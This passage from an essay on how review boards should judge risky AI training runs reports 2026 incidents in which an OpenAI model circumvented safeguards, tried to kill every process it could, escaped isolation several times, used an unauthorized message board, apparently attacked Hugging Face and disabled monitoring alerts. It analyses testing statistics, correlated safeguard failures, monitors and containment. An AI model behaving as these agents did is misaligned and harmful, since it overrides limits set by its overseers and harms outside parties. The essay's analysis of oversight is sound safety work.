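This example supports the skeptic, since OpenAI's existing evaluations had not captured the failures. But it was possible to foresee them. OpenAI had built the model to be persistent, and a reviewer could have asked which precautions worked only because earlier models gave up easily. Testers can also increase the length of a run in steps. The model needed an hour to find the weakness, so a first series of ten-minute runs would have limited what it could do while staff learned how it behaved when blocked. Some AI failures have a stress factor, such as running time or the number of agents, though others have none.

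Before restoring access, OpenAI added new evaluations and monitoring. It also trained the model to remember instructions better, because its models had got worse at this during long tasks. When the new monitor pauses a task, the user decides whether to continue. This is convenient when the alarm is false, but it gives the decision to the person who most wants the task finished.

To test the new monitoring, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI rated everything they missed as low severity. It published no counts. In one missed case, the model tried to shut down every process it had permission to stop on the machine it was using, and the command failed only because it timed out. The timeout was luck, but a low rating is still reasonable if nothing important was running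 on that machine.

OpenAI developed the safeguards after studying these incidents, then tested them on situations from the same incidents. The result is good evidence that the safeguards can catch similar behavior, but weak evidence about failures nobody has seen. OpenAI then kept adjusting the system to reduce needless interruptions, so staff were soon using a somewhat different version from the one tested.

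On July 20, the company reported no serious circumvention of safeguards in the several weeks since it had begun restoring access. The same day, it found that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. The report covered limited internal use of one model, so it provided no evidence about how a large group of agents would behave in a cyber evaluation with reduced safeguards.

### What a clean record can show

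Suppose a model has some fixed probability *p* of failing seriously each time it runs, and the runs are independent. The chance of *n* runs in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean record, a reviewer can set this chance at 5 percent and solve for *p*:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *n* is large

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the true rate were higher than 3/*n*, there would be less than a 5 percent chance of seeing *n* clean runs in a row. After 3,000 clean runs, the upper bound is 1 in 1,000. The true rate may be much lower, but the record can't rule out a rate that would produce 1,000 failures in a million uses.

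| Clean runs | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1 |

Aviation researchers encountered this limit decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered software that must have no more than a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. At that rate, a single failure would take more than a million years on average to appear with one copy running, and 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. Testing remains impractical even if bugs are fixed along the way. Using data from six programs, they estimated that finding just the last bug before reaching the target would take 45,000 to 680,000 years.

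Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar limit by asking how confident an observer should be after a period without failures. Someone who knows nothing else about a program should give even odds that it will run equally long again without failing. By that reasoning, several weeks without failures from the long-running model would justify even odds on several more. OpenAI knew much more about its model, so it could reasonably be more confident, but the extra confidence had to come from that other knowledge.

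A good record with earlier products is only limited evidence that the next one will be safe. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, an observer with no other information should put the chance of another success at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). By this formula, a developer whose methods had produced five safe models in a row would face a 1 in 7 chance of failure with the sixth. The real chance could be higher or lower, since the formula assumes that each new model is as easy to make safe as the last.

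Unlike aircraft makers, AI developers can copy a model cheaply and run thousands of tests at once, so three million short runs might be affordable. But as Butler and Finelli note, somebody also has to check whether each result is correct, which can take longer than the run itself. If a monitor notices only half of the serious failures, 3,000 apparently clean runs support a failure-rate bound of 1 in 500 instead of 1 in 1,000. If the monitor can't recognize a certain kind of failure at all, the runs provide no evidence of how often it occurs.

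Testing also can't establish the very low disaster rates that people want. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues uses a limit of one in ten million per year. A system would have to run for about 30 million years without a disaster to show from its record alone that it meets that limit. Buhl and colleagues did not propose showing it this way, and they acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to reliably assure the safety of systems with much more dangerous capabilities.

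Even the 3/*n* bound holds only for the model the team tested. Further training changes the weights and may cause new kinds of failure. Littlewood and Strigini make the same point about software repairs, because a bad repair can introduce a new fault with no limit on how much harm it does. They see no way to gain confidence in a repair except to run the repaired program for a long time. Taken strictly, this means testing starts over with each new checkpoint. That is probably too harsh for a small change, but they found no accepted measure of how similar two programs are, so a board would have no sound way to decide how much of the old test record still counts.

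The bound also requires the tests to be a fair sample of real use. If a model recognizes tests and behaves well only during them, 3,000 clean tests show only how it behaves when tested, and running more won't help. The runs must also be independent. The 1,200 agents in the July evaluation shared a message board, so counting them as 1,200 separate trials would have greatly exaggerated the evidence.

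The skeptic is largely right about probability. A board that assigns a "one in a million" chance to a serious failure of a new model almost certainly did not get that figure from testing.

### Limiting what a failure can do

A board may not need to know how a model will fail if it knows the worst the model could do with the access it has. On a machine with no outside connection, no passwords and no valuable data, most failures would waste only computing time. The board can then allow more users, longer runs or more copies in small steps. Littlewood and Strigini describe a similar approach in the British nuclear industry, whose guidelines did not let designers assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, however good it seemed. The limit encouraged designers to use separate safety mechanisms instead of relying on one program.

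The 2026 record is mixed. OpenAI's isolation failed in the coding contest, in the July attack and again in September. Each time, limiting the consequences depended on a software barrier, so a skeptic can ask how anyone knew the barrier would hold. Engineers can answer that better than they can predict what a model will do, because they can list the routes out of a network and test them. But a persistent model makes more attempts to get out, so a safeguard can become less effective even if nobody changes it.

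Adding barriers reduces risk less than multiplying their failure rates suggests. If isolation and the monitor each fail once in 1,000 times, the chance that both fail is one in a million only if the failures are independent. Butler and Finelli discuss an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson that tested this assumption on 27 versions of one program. In a million test cases, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that an input that is hard for one version tends to be hard for the others. The safeguards on an AI run may fail together for a similar reason, since a model skilled enough to find a gap in its isolation may also be able to avoid the monitor. OpenAI's agents have already switched off alerts in a monitoring system.

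The most reliable limits work without a barrier. A model can't leak records or use passwords that nobody has put within its reach, and ten agents can do less damage in an hour than 1,200. These limits reduce the harm from failures that nobody foresaw, but they also make the model less useful, and a company can't apply all of them to an agent whose job is to work in its real systems.

Limiting access worked fairly well for the long-running model. OpenAI found the problems before it expanded access, and the known harm was small. But the GitHub post could not be undone, even though OpenAI closed it quickly. If the model had posted a working attack on hospital computers instead of a training method, the same delay could have been disastrous.

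Methods that start from losses, such as STPA, can help a board choose which consequences to limit. Some failures that surprise a company have also already been listed by someone else. The hazards in Mylius's example from September 2025 included an agent creating unauthorized communication channels. He mainly meant hidden connections to outside services, but the entry would have given a reviewer a reason to ask about the kind of message board that OpenAI's agents were using by May 2026.

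### Treating surprise as a reason to stop

A board can also require the team to write down predictions that are as easy to check as an abort criterion, and to stop when the results differ, even if the difference doesn't look dangerous. The board then doesn't need a complete list of possible failures. Gulfstream adopted such a rule after the G650 crash. Engineers at the test site now compare takeoffs with computer simulations. If the aircraft behaves abnormally and they can't immediately find and correct the cause, they stop testing until they can explain it. AVweb's *NTSB* quotes Deborah Hersman, then the NTSB's chairman, as saying that the two earlier close calls "should have prompted a yellow flag".

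OpenAI followed this principle when it paused access to the long-running model, but not in May, when testing continued after a team saw agents using the unauthorized message board.

People under pressure may also try to remove a surprise without understanding it. When the G650 kept exceeding its target takeoff speeds, Gulfstream changed how the pilots raised the nose but did not find out that the targets were too low to achieve. The NTSB concluded that schedule pressure had contributed to a reluctance to question assumptions or draw attention to odd behavior. An AI team could make the same mistake by rewording a model's instructions until a strange result disappears. The team still would not know why the model had behaved that way or whether it would do so again in another setting.

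Stopping after a surprise protects people only if the first surprise is survivable. Gulfstream had two warnings before its fatal accident. SpaceShipTwo broke up about 13 seconds after its carrier aircraft released it, and no stopping rule could have worked in the moments after the copilot's mistake. A board that relies on surprises as warnings therefore has to keep early tests small enough that the first surprise does little damage.

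Frontier models also often surprise their developers. If every unexpected result stopped a large run, managers would soon find reasons to classify fewer results as unexpected. A company could limit the disruption by pausing only the work that the result affects, as Edwards does, and halting more widely only when a result casts doubt on a safeguard.

### Whether long testing can replace theory

The progress in medicine that gave O'Connor hope came without a complete theory of the body. Doctors can't predict every side effect, but long testing has taught them much about what drugs do. On this view, a field can learn to manage risks before it has a theory as exact as the physics of flight, and the lack of a theory of AI behavior is a reason to test patiently.

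Medical researchers face the same statistical limit, so they start with a few volunteers, add more in stages and watch for problems after approval. Because people may respond differently when they think they are getting a treatment, researchers in many trials also hide who receives the real drug. AI developers can similarly make tests as hard as possible to distinguish from ordinary work.

The comparison is weaker in other ways. Evidence about a drug accumulates because human bodies change little from one decade to the next and the drug's formula normally stays fixed after approval, whereas AI companies replace their leading models every few months. The long-running model also searched for a way around its safeguards, which a drug doesn't do.

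Some of what OpenAI learned in 2026 may still apply to later models. It found that its models forget instructions during long tasks, so testers of the next model can check for that. OpenAI also reports, without giving figures, that improving a model's results on evaluations built from real incidents led to safer behavior in use. O'Connor hoped for this kind of progress, but the September escape suggests it was not yet fast enough, at least for containment. He also wanted developers to keep retesting their limits as AI systems change, and he cautioned that a limit that usually keeps people safe may not always do so. His argument gives good reason to expect better understanding eventually, but a board may have to decide about a run before then.

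### When the board cannot estimate the risk

A review board could refuse any step whose risk nobody can estimate. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, which seems fair when strangers could be harmed. Littlewood and Strigini likewise write that one may question using complex computer systems in hazardous settings when nobody can show they are reliable enough.

If a board applied the policy strictly, it would block every new frontier model, because no feasible test record can show that a disaster is sufficiently unlikely. Some people would welcome that result, including the legislators who want to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. But a legislature should decide whether to halt a whole technology, and a board that refused every run would in effect be making that decision itself. Refusing every run would also prevent the small trials that could reduce the uncertainty.

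A board could instead permit the step under limits. OpenAI favors gradual deployment with monitoring and the ability to pause or return to an earlier version. A board could make this approach stricter by borrowing from the British nuclear rule and capping how much protection a team may claim for any one safeguard.

Suppose an RL run includes 100,000 attempts at a task, and the model tries to leave its environment in 1 percent of them. The isolation then has to work 1,000 times. Suppose also that the board won't assume a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, even if the team's own tests suggest one. At that rate, if the attempts are treated as independent, the chance of at least one escape is almost 10 percent. That might be acceptable if the model could only escape to an empty machine, but not if a model with Astra's hacking abilities could reach the internet. In that case, the team would need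 a separate barrier or a much smaller run. Nobody has the evidence to say that 1 in 10,000 is the right minimum for AI, and the escapes of 2026 are a reason to assume a higher failure rate.

A company can loosen limits a little at a time as people get used to the model. Limits also can't protect anyone from an irreversible step, such as publishing the weights.

The remaining policy is to rely on expert judgment, as civil aviation has done with software. Littlewood and Strigini quote airliner certification guidance whose drafters looked for a way to set numerical limits on software errors and concluded that the available methods did not justify enough confidence. The drafters asked for good development practice instead, which Littlewood and Strigini considered insufficient. Butler and Finelli saw only two options, accepting a lower standard of reliability or giving up on measuring it by experiment,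 and found neither appealing. Yet airlines have flown with such software for decades, which is a fair argument against forbidding every system whose failure rate nobody has measured.

Reviewers have less information on which to base their judgment in AI. An engineer can read flight control software and compare it with a written specification, but nobody can read a model's weights that way. Judgment can also turn into wishful thinking. The FAA officials who waived the human-error rule for SpaceShipTwo judged that Scaled's precautions would prevent hazards from human error, but the precautions did not prevent a mistake that one person could make in a moment.

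Permission under limits is the most defensible of the three policies when the company could repair the worst credible damage even if every safeguard failed. The unknown probability matters less in that case because the damage is bounded. If the worst outcome is mass deaths or something irreversible, and only an unproven barrier would prevent it, the board should recommend refusal until a smaller step has produced better evidence. Experts must still judge what the worst outcome could be, and they may be wrong. Before July 2026, a board might easily have overlooked the possibility that a cyber evaluation would harm an uninvolved company.

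When reviewers have no basis for estimating a hazard's probability, they can at least avoid implying that they do. They should write "unknown" on the form instead of "remote", and the company's rules should treat "unknown" as the highest probability level. The decision would then go to the most senior official, who could not later claim that the reviewers had called the danger small.
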